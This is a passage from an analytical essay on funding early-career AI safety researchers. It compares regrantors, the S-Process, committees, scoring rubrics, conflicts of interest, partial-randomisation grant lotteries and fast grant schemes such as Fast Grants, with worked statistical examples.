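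A small fund could therefore rank applicants by average score and give each member two champion votes per round. A member who uses one would have to write down what they know that the others don't. Having only two votes gives members a reason to save them for subjects they understand, though this may not work for members who are confident about every subject.

The 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to the investor Jaan Tallinn, shows how far enthusiastic evaluators can differ from the average. Twelve evaluators worked in three groups, and the fund also averaged the views of all twelve to create a simulated evaluator with its own budget. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists 88 recommendations. Of these, 57 included no money from the simulated evaluator, and 30 of those got all their money from a single group. These figures overstate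 the disagreement, because the simulated evaluator had only $3.6 million of the $34.3 million to allocate and may have run out before it reached other projects it rated well.

### Individual regrantors

A regrantor can make a grant without a colleague's agreement. Manifund launched its programme in 2023 with $1.5 million from an anonymous donor, and in 2025 its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. With another $2 million, Manifund would give 10 to 15 people budgets of $100,000 each and add to the budgets of those whose grants it found exciting. With $5 million, it would give budgets of $200,000 each to 15 people with a good record and $50,000 each to 20 others.

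Regrantors can consider requests that would be too small for a committee. Half of the 146 grants in Manifund's latest annual cycle were for about $6,000 or less. One regrantor paid $502 towards a researcher's trip from China to a conference, and another paid $32,000 for someone to spend three months moving into AI safety. But regrantors also support organisations that could easily apply elsewhere. Five of them gave a total of $365,000 to the research group Forethought, 18% of the money in that cycle.

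Manifund's account of its results describes six hits. Two of them are close to what an early-career funder hopes for:

- Rob Long received $7,200 in 2023 to study AI consciousness for five weeks when he would otherwise have been applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and has tested Anthropic's models for signs of welfare.
- Joseph Bloom had been working independently for six months when he received $25,000 for six more. He released SAE Lens, a widely used interpretability tool, and now leads work on model transparency at the AI Security Institute.

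Manifund's biggest claim is about Timaeus, a research organisation that started with $143,000 from four regrantors. Timaeus later merged with Resolution and won a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund treats its own grant like an investor's stake in a start-up and calculates that it would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the whole regranting budget to date. The later grant shows that another funder was impressed, but not that the research has made AI safer. Timaeus might also have found its first money elsewhere if the regrantors had not funded it.

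The six hits received about $740,000, or 15% of all the money regrantors had given. Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the value of hits-based giving, which is true if those successes depended on its money. It concedes that its $335,000 for Apollo Research was less impressive, because Apollo had already raised $2 million, but it names no failures. All the grants are public, so an outsider could investigate what happened to the other 85% of the money.

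Manifund also argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This is plausible because most researchers know of a few promising people whom funders have missed, but rarely as many as fifty. It is a good reason to give many regrantors small budgets at first and increase them slowly.

The main danger is that a weak applicant can keep asking regrantors until one says yes. If each of 13 regrantors has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a project, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one approves it is 75%. Wrongly funding a few months of study loses the fund only money, but one optimistic regrantor should not be able to approve a project that could do serious damage, such as publishing instructions for an attack.

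Some donors can choose grants themselves instead of delegating. Manifund's *Money, taste, dealflow, hustle, trust* describes how Leo Gao makes small grants with money he earned at OpenAI, so he doesn't have to trust anyone else's judgement or persuade anyone to trust his. Newly wealthy employees of AI companies who know the field could do the same and pay an organisation to handle the contracts.

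### How the S-Process works

The S-Process lets people with different views fund their favourites while sharing the cost of projects they all like. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used it to advise Tallinn, and Lightcone Commons opened it to many funders at once in the summer of 2026:

1. Applicants describe their work, what they would do with the money and who is involved. They can be individuals, charities or companies.
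2. Each evaluator writes a funding order. It might begin with project Alpha until another dollar there would do no more good than a dollar for project Beta, then continue with both until project Gamma is equally good.
3. Each funder sets a budget and writes a similar order for evaluators. A funder might follow Alice's recommendations until they are only as good as Bob's, and then follow both. Funders can also choose projects directly.
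4. The algorithm combines the orders. Funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their total budgets, so funders giving $300,000 and $100,000 would pay $30,000 and $10,000 of a shared $40,000 grant.
5. Funders see the resulting grants and can change their orders or budgets, which gives the others a chance to respond. Once everyone approves, they have two months to pay. Lightcone Commons bars anyone who fails to do so from future rounds.

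Funders can want to support the same project but disagree about how much it needs. Suppose a funder with a $300,000 budget thinks a project should get $100,000, and a funder with a $100,000 budget thinks it should get $150,000. They split the first $100,000 into $75,000 and $25,000, and the smaller funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone. The smaller funder has then spent three quarters of its budget on one project, so it needs to be very sure about it.

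Sharing the cost of popular projects leaves more money for unusual ones. Suppose two evaluators each direct $200,000. Both want the same well-known group to receive $100,000, and each also wants to fund a different, unusual project that needs $150,000. If neither knows the other's plans, the group might receive $200,000, leaving each unusual project $50,000 short. Under the S-Process, each evaluator gives the group $50,000 and can fully fund their unusual project. Lightcone Commons has no vetoes, so neither evaluator can block the other's choice.

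The rule also rewards people who hide their preferences. If one of the two leaves the well-known group off their list, the other pays for all of it. Participants can normally see each other's funding orders and notice a suspicious omission, but they may find it hard to prove that an evaluator secretly likes a project.

Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, and the platform charges another 3%. Manifund notes that paying evaluators a percentage might encourage them to recommend more spending. A more serious problem for early-career researchers is that a $20,000 grant earns the evaluator $400, while a $1 million grant earns $20,000. If both take a day to investigate, an evaluator who cares about the fee will neglect the smaller one. A flat fee per application would remove this incentive.

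### The S-Process in practice

A participant in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round liked the idea but thought it was poorly executed. According to *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), the evaluators' work was supposed to take 30 hours but took much longer. At one point they had an hour to look at 150 to 200 applications and rate their interest in each, or about 20 seconds per application. Applications were so long that the participant probably read none in full.

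In the S-Process, evaluators also draw curves showing how much good they think each extra dollar would do. One experienced evaluator's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. When questioned about this, the evaluator changed some of them. An evaluator who draws a curve badly can misdirect money without noticing, whereas a committee member who gives a wrong score at least knows what they meant by it.

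The organisation that runs the fund replied that evaluators had to skim every proposal but form opinions on only 50, and that they could divide the work. It added that the number of proposals had risen from about 120 to 200 in a year. The critic still thought the fund achieved more than half of what a better process could achieve with the same money. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore subjects they don't know, which should help, but a beginner's application might then reach the end of a round without any evaluator considering it carefully.

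The choice of evaluators can matter more than the algorithm. In the 2025 round, the fund expected the three evaluators in its "Freedom" group to direct $2 million to $4 million, but they directed $14 million, nearly as much as the six in the main group. A funder that joins a pooled round should therefore spend most of its time deciding which evaluators to trust. Lightcone Commons suggests about 10 hours for a funder that doesn't already know the evaluators, compared with 50 for one that wants to choose projects directly.

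### Who should judge

Coefficient Giving's staff argue that the field has too few full-time grantmakers. In a 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, they estimated that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire this money would usually go unspent for another year. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, roughly estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work. While working at Coefficient Giving, he regularly saw staff reject proposals that were plausibly good enough, or leave them in a queue, because nobody had time to assess them.

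The blogger Scott Alexander objected that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to direct millions of dollars. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do it too, and if it doesn't, the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop. A senior member of Coefficient Giving's staff replied that some promising organisations want more varied funders, while others are waiting for a review. He also expected the new staff to spend most of their time identifying gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes much longer than judging applications.

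Other commenters doubted that grantmakers were scarce, since more than 1,500 people had applied for the jobs. Coefficient Giving says it often hires fewer people than planned because too few meet its standard, and managers have little time to supervise those who don't. That may be a good reason to be selective, but it suggests that the shortage is partly of managers.

It is also unclear how well recruiting founders works. Hazell mentions Coefficient Giving's first $250,000 grant to what became MATS, but students were already running it as a side project, so the funder spotted a good idea rather than creating one.

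Caleb Parikh preferred part-time practitioners as grantmakers when he led the Long-Term Future Fund, partly because people usually need years of experience in an area before they have the conviction to back its overlooked or low-status ideas. According to *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, the fund's rotating staff always included several people who knew AI safety well, and usually some of them were working in the field.

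The fund's experience shows the drawbacks of this arrangement. An earlier chair, Asya Bergal, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* that even very conscientious people struggled to fit grantmaking around a main job, and that without a manager they couldn't be relied on to keep regular hours or meet deadlines. Linch Zhang's *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* adds that most of the grantmakers were *very* part-time and did this work on top of long days elsewhere. Parikh himself accepts that dedicated staff help a great deal with large numbers of small grants.

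The two sides mostly have different grants in mind. A grantmaker would have to make 600 grants of $50,000 to direct $30 million a year. The screening and review procedure in the previous section takes about 14 hours per grant, so someone working 1,700 hours a year could make about 120, worth $6 million. A large foundation can therefore give away more money by assigning its staff bigger grants, and early-career researchers will tend to wait or go elsewhere.

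For small grants, the best arrangement is probably one full-time person who runs the process and a few practitioners who judge the applications. The full-time person can contact referees, organise interviews and answer applicants. An alignment researcher can then spend an evening a week reading plans and work samples, without having to keep track of correspondence.

### Whether to use formal criteria

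In June 2025 the head of a Washington advocacy group published a long criticism of the methods used by several alignment funders that had turned the group down. He checked the backgrounds of AI safety grantmaking staff at five major funders and found nobody who had made grants outside the effective altruism movement. The rejection letters he received contained no scores and gave only general reasons, if any.

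He had spent five years running grant rounds for homelessness services. In those rounds, a written rubric might give a project up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. Independent judges scored the parts that couldn't be counted, and everyone could see the results. He wanted alignment funders to adopt similar rubrics, publish them in advance and explain in writing whenever they overruled the total score.

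Funders' staff gave several reasons for not using formal criteria. One worried that applicants would chase points instead of doing useful work. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functioning fund had such criteria, and said his fund deliberately chose managers with different principles. Another manager had once hoped to estimate how much each grant would reduce the risk of catastrophe, but came to think such estimates were too hard to get right.

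Some functioning funds have formal criteria, as the homelessness rubrics show. Some alignment funders also publish lists of what they look for. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* lists the applicant's track record and a clear account of how the work would reduce AI risk, though the fund will still support projects whose case is vague. Applicants can learn from such a list what to write about, but two reviewers can interpret it very differently.

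The critic's evidence comes mainly from his own rejections, and research insights are much harder to count than apartments. But he is probably right that funders should score each criterion separately, since structured interviews work much better than unstructured ones. Managers with different principles can use the same criteria but weight them differently.

If funders publish how many points each kind of answer earns, applicants and their AI tools will write applications to match. A sensible compromise is to publish the criteria with a few examples of strong and weak applications, keep the detailed scoring guide private, and tell rejected finalists which criterion counted most against them. The critic's written explanations for overruling a score would work well with champion votes.

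### Conflicts of interest

Experts in a small field often know the people they are judging. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was one of the six main-group evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, which recommended $1.6 million for his institute. Only $46,000 of that came from the main group, so most of the grant can't have come from his vote. But evaluators discuss applications with each other, and the published totals can't show how much a colleague's presence influenced their recommendations.

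Lightcone Commons has similar overlaps. Oliver Habryka runs it, evaluates grants on it and was a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund planned to put about $2 million into the first round, and Lightcone waived its fees of about $100,000 on that contribution. A commenter on the fund's announcement pointed out that fees are a minor part of the problem, because the managers are likely to give money to friends and former colleagues.

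Regrantors face the same temptation with fewer checks, although Manifund publishes their grants and reasons. Some also disclose their connections. One who gave $50,000 to Lightcone disclosed that her employer had been working with it. In May 2026 Neel Nanda gave $19,000 to the project "MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning", which appears to come from fellows he mentored. He could probably judge it unusually well, but he also had an interest in its success.

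A fund can't limit its evaluators to people who know none of the applicants. Suppose each of six evaluators knows 30% of applicants, and these connections are independent. Only 12% of applicants would be strangers to all six, but 99% would have at least two evaluators who didn't know them. In reality, the same well-known applicants will tend to know all the evaluators, so a fund needs an outside reader for them.

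Evaluators should not vote on applications from partners, housemates, close friends, employers, or people they currently supervise. Evaluators with weaker connections to an applicant, such as having once shared an office, can vote if they tell the other evaluators. A regrantor who wants to fund a student or collaborator should need the approval of someone with no stake in the project.

### Applicants who know nobody

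Regranting is good at finding people whom regrantors have already met. Manifund acknowledges that everyone's view is limited by their contacts, location and expertise, so it chooses many regrantors. That helps only if the regrantors know different people. Five alignment researchers in San Francisco will mostly know the same newcomers, and it's possible that none of them knows a capable programmer in Lagos.

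Open applications give outsiders a better chance if someone reads them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund normally guarantees consideration in its main round only after an applicant wins approval for a small early grant, which adds another stage at which an outsider can fail. Lightcone Commons doesn't require this and also imports applications from other funders, so an outsider may reach several evaluators with one form.

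Evaluating applicants whom a fund doesn't already know can be worth the effort. Coefficient Giving says that much of its success in starting organisations has come from founders outside its immediate networks. A fund could ask each regrantor to reserve a quarter of the budget for people they hadn't met before the application, and have two committee members read every finalist's work before they see any references. It should also compare the share of strangers among its finalists with the share among its grantees. If strangers make up half the finalists but only a tenth of the grantees, they may be weaker applicants, but the fund should check whether its decisions rest mainly on references.

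### Which structure suits which grant

| Kind of grant | Suitable structure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about $10,000 for travel, computing or a short trial | One regrantor | A full review could cost a large part of the grant |
| $10,000 to $100,000 for someone with a short record | Committee of three with open applications | Several readings reduce the influence of luck and personal ties |
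| An unusual project that only one evaluator understands | Champion vote or a specialist regrantor | An average would mostly reflect the views of people who don't know the subject |
| More than $100,000 for a project that several funders like | S-Process | Funders can share the cost and agree on the total |
| Any project that could cause serious harm | Committee in which any member can veto | One person's mistake could cost far more than the grant |

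A fund with $2 million a year could put $1.6 million through a committee and give four regrantors $100,000 each. It should choose regrantors who know people the committee doesn't, such as a mathematician in India or an engineer who teaches evening classes, because they are more likely to find people who would never have applied.

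## When to draw lots

Some applicants will be so close to the cutoff that nobody can tell who is better. Suppose three reviewers score out of ten, each with a reliability of 0.2, and a single reviewer's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. If quality and errors follow bell curves, an applicant who averages 7.4 has a 55% chance of being better than one who averages 7.2. With a full point between them, the chance is still only 72%.

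Several science funders settle such cases by lot. This is called partial randomisation because reviewers first remove the weak applications, and the funder draws lots only among the rest.

Still, 55% is more than 50%, so even a poor ranking is slightly better than none. A funder who cares only about the average quality of recipients should therefore never draw lots. Drawing lots makes sense only if another benefit, such as fairness or saved time, outweighs the loss of quality.

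### Three designs

In a threshold lottery, reviewers decide only whether each application is good enough, and everyone who passes has the same chance of being funded. *The experimental research funder's handbook* (Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues) describes how the Health Research Council of New Zealand has done this since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which pay NZ$150,000 for early ideas in health research. Three reviewers read each anonymous proposal and say whether it could be transformative and whether it is workable. They don't score or rank it. Staff then assign a random number to each proposal that passes and fund the proposals in numerical order until the money runs out.

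The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, adopted the same design for its small research grants in 2022. About 60% of applications pass the threshold and enter the draw, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025).

In a middle-band lottery, the funder accepts the best applications, rejects the worst and draws lots among the rest. The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) uses one for its 1000 Ideas programme, which gives small grants for speculative research. In the first call, a jury judged 43 proposals worth funding and chose 12 of them, and the fund drew another 12 from the remaining 31.

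The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, also drew lots from 2017 to 2020. It drew from all the sound proposals, including those the jury had already chosen, so that it could compare the jury's choices with a random sample.

The third design is a tie-break, which a panel uses only when it can't reach a decision. The Swiss National Science Foundation tried this in 2019 with fellowships that send young researchers abroad. Panels scored the proposals and discussed those in the middle. If they still couldn't separate the ones at the cutoff, a panel member drew numbered capsules from a bowl. Over two calls, 12 proposals entered the draw, about 4% of the total, and eight of them were funded. Panels found it hard to tell from the scores which proposals were really tied, so the foundation later developed a statistical ranking that estimates how uncertain each proposal's position is.

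### What a lottery costs in quality

Suppose a fund has money for 10% of applicants and uses the three reviewers described above, whose average score has a reliability of 0.43. If it funds the top 10% by average score, its recipients will be 1.15 standard deviations better than the mean applicant.

Now suppose the fund supports the top 5% outright and draws lots among the next 10%, giving each of them an even chance. The scores of the top 5% average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, and those of the next 10% average 1.30, so recipients' scores average 1.68. Multiplying by the square root of the reliability gives an average quality of 1.10. If the fund instead draws lots among the whole top half, whose scores average 0.80, recipients' average quality is only 0.52.

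| How the fund chooses 10% of applicants | Average quality of recipients | Value of their work, with heavy-tailed payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% by score | 1.15 | 4.1 |
| Top 8%, then lots among the next 4% | 1.14 | 4.1 |
| Top 5%, then lots among the next 10% | 1.10 | 3.9 |
| Lots among the top 20% | 0.92 | 2.9 |
| Lots among the top half | 0.52 | 1.7 |
| Lots among everyone | 0 | 1.0 |

The last column is for a hits-based funder. Its values are multiples of the value of the average applicant's work, assuming that each extra standard deviation of quality multiplies the value of someone's work by five. Every lottery loses more of the benefit of selection when the tail is this heavy. Drawing among the next 10% loses 4% of that benefit in the bell-curve version and 6% in the heavy-tailed one. Drawing among the top half loses 55% and 77%, respectively.

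A narrow lottery therefore reduces quality only slightly, while a wide one reduces it considerably. "Quality" here again means the verdict of a very large panel. The losses would be smaller if that verdict were a poor guide to how the research turned out. If the correlation between them were only 0.5, all the figures in the middle column would halve.

Studies of real decisions fit this picture fairly well. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) examined 10,625 papers rejected by a large machine learning conference and asked which ones the conference should have accepted if it had had more room. Choosing the papers with the highest average scores led to more citations than drawing lots did. But Wang's lottery included all the rejected papers, even the hopeless ones, so the study tested only a very wide lottery.

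Scores seem to matter less near the cutoff. Wang cites a study of the American heart research institute, which received extra money and used it to fund 165 projects that had just missed its usual cutoff. The study found no clear difference in citations per dollar between these projects and the 458 that had met the cutoff. This suggests that the institute would have lost little by drawing lots between projects on either side of the cutoff, though it doesn't prove that the two groups were equally good.

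Wang's main result was that papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as papers drawn at random, and worse than those with the highest average scores. This is a reason not to let a single high score override the average. It is less direct evidence about champion votes that members must justify in writing, because Wang had to infer enthusiasm from the scores. The Austrian and Volkswagen juries had similar votes but rarely used them.

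### Letting the odds rise with the score

In all three designs, an applicant just below the middle band has no chance, while one just inside it may have an even chance, so a single reviewer's whim can still decide the outcome. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) tested existing designs on reviews from two machine learning conferences and the Swiss foundation. They found that changing one review by one point could change an applicant's chance by more than 0.3.

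*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out a related problem with threshold lotteries. If everyone above the bar has the same chance, a proposal can win over one that is clearly better.

Goldberg and colleagues propose making the chance of winning rise steadily with the score:

chance = *w* × score + *b*, but never below 0 or above 1

The funder chooses *w*, which sets how steeply the chance of a grant rises with score, and then adjusts *b* until the chances add up to the number of grants. Suppose six applicants compete for three grants, and the chance rises from 0 at a score of 5 to 1 at a score of 8. Applicants who score 8.5, 7.4, 6.5, 6.5, 5.6 and 4 then have chances of 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which add up to three. If one of three reviewers gave an applicant who scored 6.5 an extra point, that applicant's chance would rise by about 0.08 after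 the funder readjusted *b*.

There is a simple way to draw exactly three winners with unequal odds. The funder lays the applicants' chances end to end along a line three units long and picks a random starting point in the first unit. It then funds the applicants whose chances cover that point and the points one and two units further along. If the starting point is 0.4, the winners are the first, second and fourth applicants.

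This takes a spreadsheet and a paragraph of explanation. A fund that wants applicants to understand the draw immediately may prefer drawing capsules from a bowl. The choice of method hardly matters when only a few people are tied.

### Who applies, and what they think

After the British Academy introduced its lottery, applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100. By January 2025, more than 40 of its award holders were independent researchers.

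Some of that growth might have happened anyway. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared applicants for the small grants with applicants for two of the academy's fellowships, before and after the lottery began. They estimated that the switch brought in about 500 extra applicants a year, much less than the raw totals suggest, since the academy runs two rounds a year. Applicant numbers grew at both elite and other universities, and the number of Asian and British Asian applicants grew disproportionately.

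The lottery's effect on these applicants' chances once they had applied is less clear. People of Asian heritage rose from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of winners, so their share of winners was still slightly below their share of applicants. That gap comes from either chance or the quality threshold, since a fair draw gives every entrant the same odds. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* reports a better result for all non-white researchers, who rose from 25% to 35% of applicants and from 19% to 34% of winners.

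Not all other funders have seen a surge in applications. Applications to the Swiss fellowships did not rise, probably because applicants could see that lots would decide very few cases. The Austrian scheme evaluated 306 applications in its first call and 222 in 2025. But Davies and Ingram's *Sceptics and champions* cites a review that found increases at three other funders, apparently because researchers thought they had a better chance of funding.

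Most applicants accept drawing lots for small, speculative grants, though winners are more likely to accept it than unfunded applicants. Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*, found that 81% of winners and 57% of unfunded applicants considered lots acceptable for such grants. About half of each group associated lots with a greater risk of funding weak projects. In a New Zealand survey answered mostly by winners, 63% of respondents approved of lots for the Explorer Grants, but only 40% wanted them in other schemes. The Volkswagen Foundation surveyed only its grant recipients. More than 80% thought the lottery encouraged risky proposals, but 48% worried that it could harm recipients' reputations.

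Davies and Ingram met more resistance when they ran a small trial at the University of Leeds, which was funding projects to improve its research culture. Of 26 new applications, six met all the criteria and won outright, 14 failed, and the other six went into a draw. The first application drawn used up the remaining money. Four of the 12 applicants who answered a survey were not at all convinced by the reasons for using lots, including two who had won grants. One reviewer was unhappy that the applications she had thought strongest lost to others that were merely good enough.

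### Arguments for drawing lots

The simplest argument for a lottery is that it is honest about the role chance already plays in funding. Wang cites an Australian analysis estimating that 59% of funded grants would sometimes have missed out with different reviewers. Vingre, in *Funding high-risk research*, reports that many Austrian interviewees saw the same "hidden randomness" in ordinary review and thought a lottery just made it explicit. An applicant who loses a draw also knows that she was good enough, which she could not learn from a standard rejection.

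A funder can be honest without a lottery, though, by telling people who narrowly missed out that the decision could easily have gone the other way. Drawing lots makes this message more believable, but winners also learn that they were lucky, which some may not want on their CVs. The Swiss foundation tells everyone whether lots decided their case, while the Volkswagen Foundation and the Austrian Science Fund never told winners how they had been chosen.

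A second argument is that a random draw is unbiased, but reviewers still decide who enters it. A narrow lottery therefore does almost nothing about bias in their scores. Suppose outsiders are as good as everyone else but make up a small share of applicants, and reviewers mark them down by 0.3 standard deviations. If a fund takes the top 10% by score, 10% of insiders succeed and only 5.7% of outsiders. If it funds the top 5% and draws lots among the next 10% for the remaining grants, the outsiders' success rate rises to just 5.8%. Drawing lots for every grant among the top half raises it to 7.6%, but greatly lowers the quality of the applicants funded.

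Hiding applicants' names tackles the problem more directly, and applicants like it better. In Austria, 97% of winners and 85% of unfunded applicants approved of anonymous review. But in a field as small as alignment, reviewers will often guess who wrote a proposal, and a fund can't assess an applicant's earlier work without knowing who did it. The fund can still have reviewers score the research plan before they see the name.

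Many supporters hope that lots will also help unconventional ideas. Vingre, Machado and colleagues report that among proposals in the Austrian draw, applicants with more novel earlier publications were more likely to win, and those with more highly cited work were less likely to. But a fair draw gives every proposal the same odds, so this pattern must be due to chance or to how the analysis grouped the applications. A lottery can only weaken the effect of a jury's preferences, and the Austrian jury may not have disliked risk. Of the applicants it funded outright, 57% strongly agreed that their idea was risky, compared with 46% of those who went into the draw and 40% of those it rejected. The first two groups had only 30 and 39 people, so the difference between them could easily be chance.

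Projects in the Austrian programme had more varied citation results than those in the fund's main programme. The programme also offers smaller grants, hides applicants' names and openly tolerates failure, any of which could explain the difference.

Only weak evidence supports the last common argument for lots, which is that they save reviewers' time. Four of the seven reviewers who answered the Leeds survey said they had spent as long as usual, and the other three weren't sure. Lots spared the Volkswagen jury its hardest choices but didn't reduce its work. Applicants don't save much time either, since three quarters of respondents in New Zealand had spent as long on their proposals as they otherwise would have.

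The detailed review is well worth its cost if it predicts finalists' later work even modestly, though a fund could save more by skipping it. In the earlier example of 500 applicants and 120 finalists, drawing 40 names from the finalists would save 420 hours of interviews, trial tasks and reference checks. At $100 an hour that is $42,000, about 2% of what the fund would spend on 40 grants of $50,000. If the full review correlated at even 0.3 with the quality of finalists' later work, choosing the best third would raise the average quality of recipients' work by about a third of a standard deviation compared with a lottery.

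### Arguments against

The most serious practical objection is that a lottery with equal odds for everyone who clears an easy bar attracts more applications. If 500 extra people each spend two days applying, they use up 1,000 working days, and the number of grants stays the same. AI makes this worse because anyone can now quickly produce a passable proposal, which has the same chance in such a lottery as an excellent one. A fund can limit each person to one application, but the better remedy is to draw lots only within a narrow band of proposals that reviewers rate about equally. The Swiss experience suggests that people don't apply in the hope of winning a tie-break.

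A rise in applications can lead to better recipients if the extra applicants include strong people who had assumed the funder would never choose them, and if the funder reviews them properly. An alignment funder could get some of this benefit by advertising more widely and saying clearly that it funds people without contacts or credentials.

Drawing lots also discards information that the scores don't include. A committee member may know that one applicant has just received another offer, that two finalists plan nearly the same experiment, or that a third would fill a gap in a new research group. In a small field, such facts can matter more than a fraction of a point. Before the draw, members should share what they know about the applicants in the band, and the fund should move up or down anyone whom these facts clearly affect. Only applicants who are still tied should enter the draw.

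Finally, drawing lots doesn't screen out dangerous projects. A wide lottery is riskier because more of the possible winners have had only a light check. Funders can remove most of this risk by checking for harm before the draw and letting any one reader remove a project. This won't catch harms that nobody foresees, but neither will an ordinary committee.

### Lots in alignment funding

It is unclear whether any alignment funder has drawn lots. The funders that Goldberg and colleagues say use lotteries are mostly national science agencies, academies and large foundations, and none specialises in alignment. The best-documented selection processes in the field, including those of MATS and the Long-Term Future Fund, rely on people's judgement. The S-Process uses an algorithm but also relies on people's judgement.

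The science funders' results should apply only partly to alignment funders. Their schemes mostly support established academics, who keep their salaries if they lose. For someone living on savings, losing a draw could mean leaving the field. But alignment grants to individuals are small, short and exploratory, like the grants for which applicants most readily accept lots. FWF plans to keep using lots in its programme, depending on how strong the competition is, and is considering them for other programmes.

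A fund with 40 grants and 120 finalists could give 30 grants outright and draw lots for the other ten among the next 20 finalists. If the fund ranked finalists by the average of three reviewers' scores, the draw would lower the quality of its recipients by about 0.01 standard deviations, which is too little to worry about. Nobody would have to argue over the last ten places, where friendship with an applicant could easily decide who gets funded. The draw's ten winners and ten losers would also form similar groups whose later work the fund could compare.

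The fund should publish the rules in advance and accept the first draw. The Leeds team meant well in planning to draw again if the first draw favoured a privileged group, but a funder who can reject a draw has some control over who wins, so applicants have less reason to trust the draw. If the fund wants a certain mix of people, it should write that into the rules, for example by running separate draws.

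Rejection letters also need to make clear whether an applicant failed the quality check or lost the draw, because some applicants at Leeds couldn't tell. In Austria, applicants who lose the draw get about half a page of feedback and may resubmit the next year, while other rejected applicants may not. An alignment fund that runs several rounds a year could go further and automatically enter applicants who lose one draw in the next. With an even chance each time, only a quarter of the applicants in the first draw would lose twice.

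## How fast to decide and how much to check

Entering unlucky applicants in the next draw helps only those who can wait for it. Someone living on savings may need an answer within weeks. A fund can answer sooner by reading applications less carefully or skipping checks, but then it may make worse grants. It can also cut the time applications spend in a queue, which doesn't make the decisions worse.

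### Fast Grants

In April 2020, economist Tyler Cowen, bioengineer Patrick Hsu and Stripe CEO Patrick Collison started Fast Grants to pay for COVID-19 research. They had expected the US government to release money within days. RealKM's *COVID-19 pandemic demonstrates both strength and weakness of science funding models* (2021) quotes them saying they were surprised to hear from top scientists that funding was not readily available.

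The COVID-19 funding scheme took ten days to set up, using philanthropists' money. Scientists could fill in the form in under 30 minutes, about 20 reviewers made decisions within 48 hours, and the money arrived within a week. Research Money's *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* reports that the first batch of decisions came over Easter weekend.

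That pace left little time for reading. Fast Grants received 4,000 applications in its first week. If the 20 reviewers had split them evenly, with one reader per application, each would have had 200 to read, or 33 hours of work at ten minutes per application. Later rounds took two weeks. George Mason University's *Making Science Fast* reports 200 grants in total, so at most about one applicant in 20 succeeded.

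The founders later surveyed the recipients. Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* reports that 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant sped it up by "a few months". One grant went to SalivaDirect, a successful saliva test from Yale that could not get timely funding from the university's School of Public Health.

A survey of winners can't settle whether the speed was worth its cost, for several reasons:

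- The 64% figure measures the effect of the money more than the effect of speed. A slower grant might also have made some of those projects possible.
- Recipients can only guess what they would have done otherwise, and grateful ones may guess generously.
- Even if a project would not have happened, the same scientists would have worked on something else, which might have been nearly as useful.
- The survey left out the rejected applicants, so it can't show how many good proposals the reviewers missed in their hurry.

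The recipients the founders mention worked at places like Yale, Stanford and Berkeley. Their universities already knew who they were and could receive the money. A fund for independent researchers has to check who its applicants are itself. On the other hand, delays may hurt independent researchers more, because a professor whose grant is late usually still has a salary.

### The case against fast funding

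In *Not so fast with fast funding*, Holmes and Rubin (2022) accept that Fast Grants worked in the pandemic but argue against making its approach the standard. They expect that doing so would seriously harm transparency and equity, and doubt that fast funding would make science more creative or efficient.

InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles non-profits, cites 2020 press reports in which infectious disease specialists and other scientists doubted that such hasty review could produce well-constructed studies. It also describes a preference for applicants with prominent backgrounds and flashy affiliations.

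Bias towards prestigious universities matters most for early-career researchers. A reviewer with ten minutes may rely on the university's name because it is much faster to take in than a research plan. Slow review also favours applicants from prestigious universities, but rushing probably makes the bias worse. To reduce it, reviewers could score the plan before they see the CV, which adds almost no time.

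Transparency is easier to fix. A fund that decides in two days can still publish each grant with a few sentences explaining why it was made, as Manifund's regrantors do.

### Other rapid schemes

The US National Science Foundation tried small, fast grants long before the pandemic. *Small, Fast Grants at the National Science Foundation* (Lang, 2024) describes a 2013 evaluation of the agency's Small Grants for Exploratory Research. Caroline Wagner and Jeffrey Alexander, who did the evaluation, found that one grant in ten led to transformative results.

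That would please most hits-based funders, but Lang gives no comparable figure for the agency's ordinary grants, so it is hard to tell how much better the small ones did. He also has a stake in the question, since he runs a non-profit that makes small science grants and his essay asks for donations to it.

In 2009 the agency replaced the programme with two others, EAGER for exploratory research and RAPID for urgent research. Its director urged staff to spend up to 5% of their budgets on them. Together they never reached 3%, even in 2020 when COVID-19 drove up demand. Lang suggests hiring programme managers whose only job is to make small, fast grants. This seems sensible, because staff who handle both small and large grants can spend their budgets with much less effort by making large ones. Lang's non-profit made 250 grants in three years with one half-time employee and a few dozen scientists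 who chose recipients, although most grants were under $10,000.

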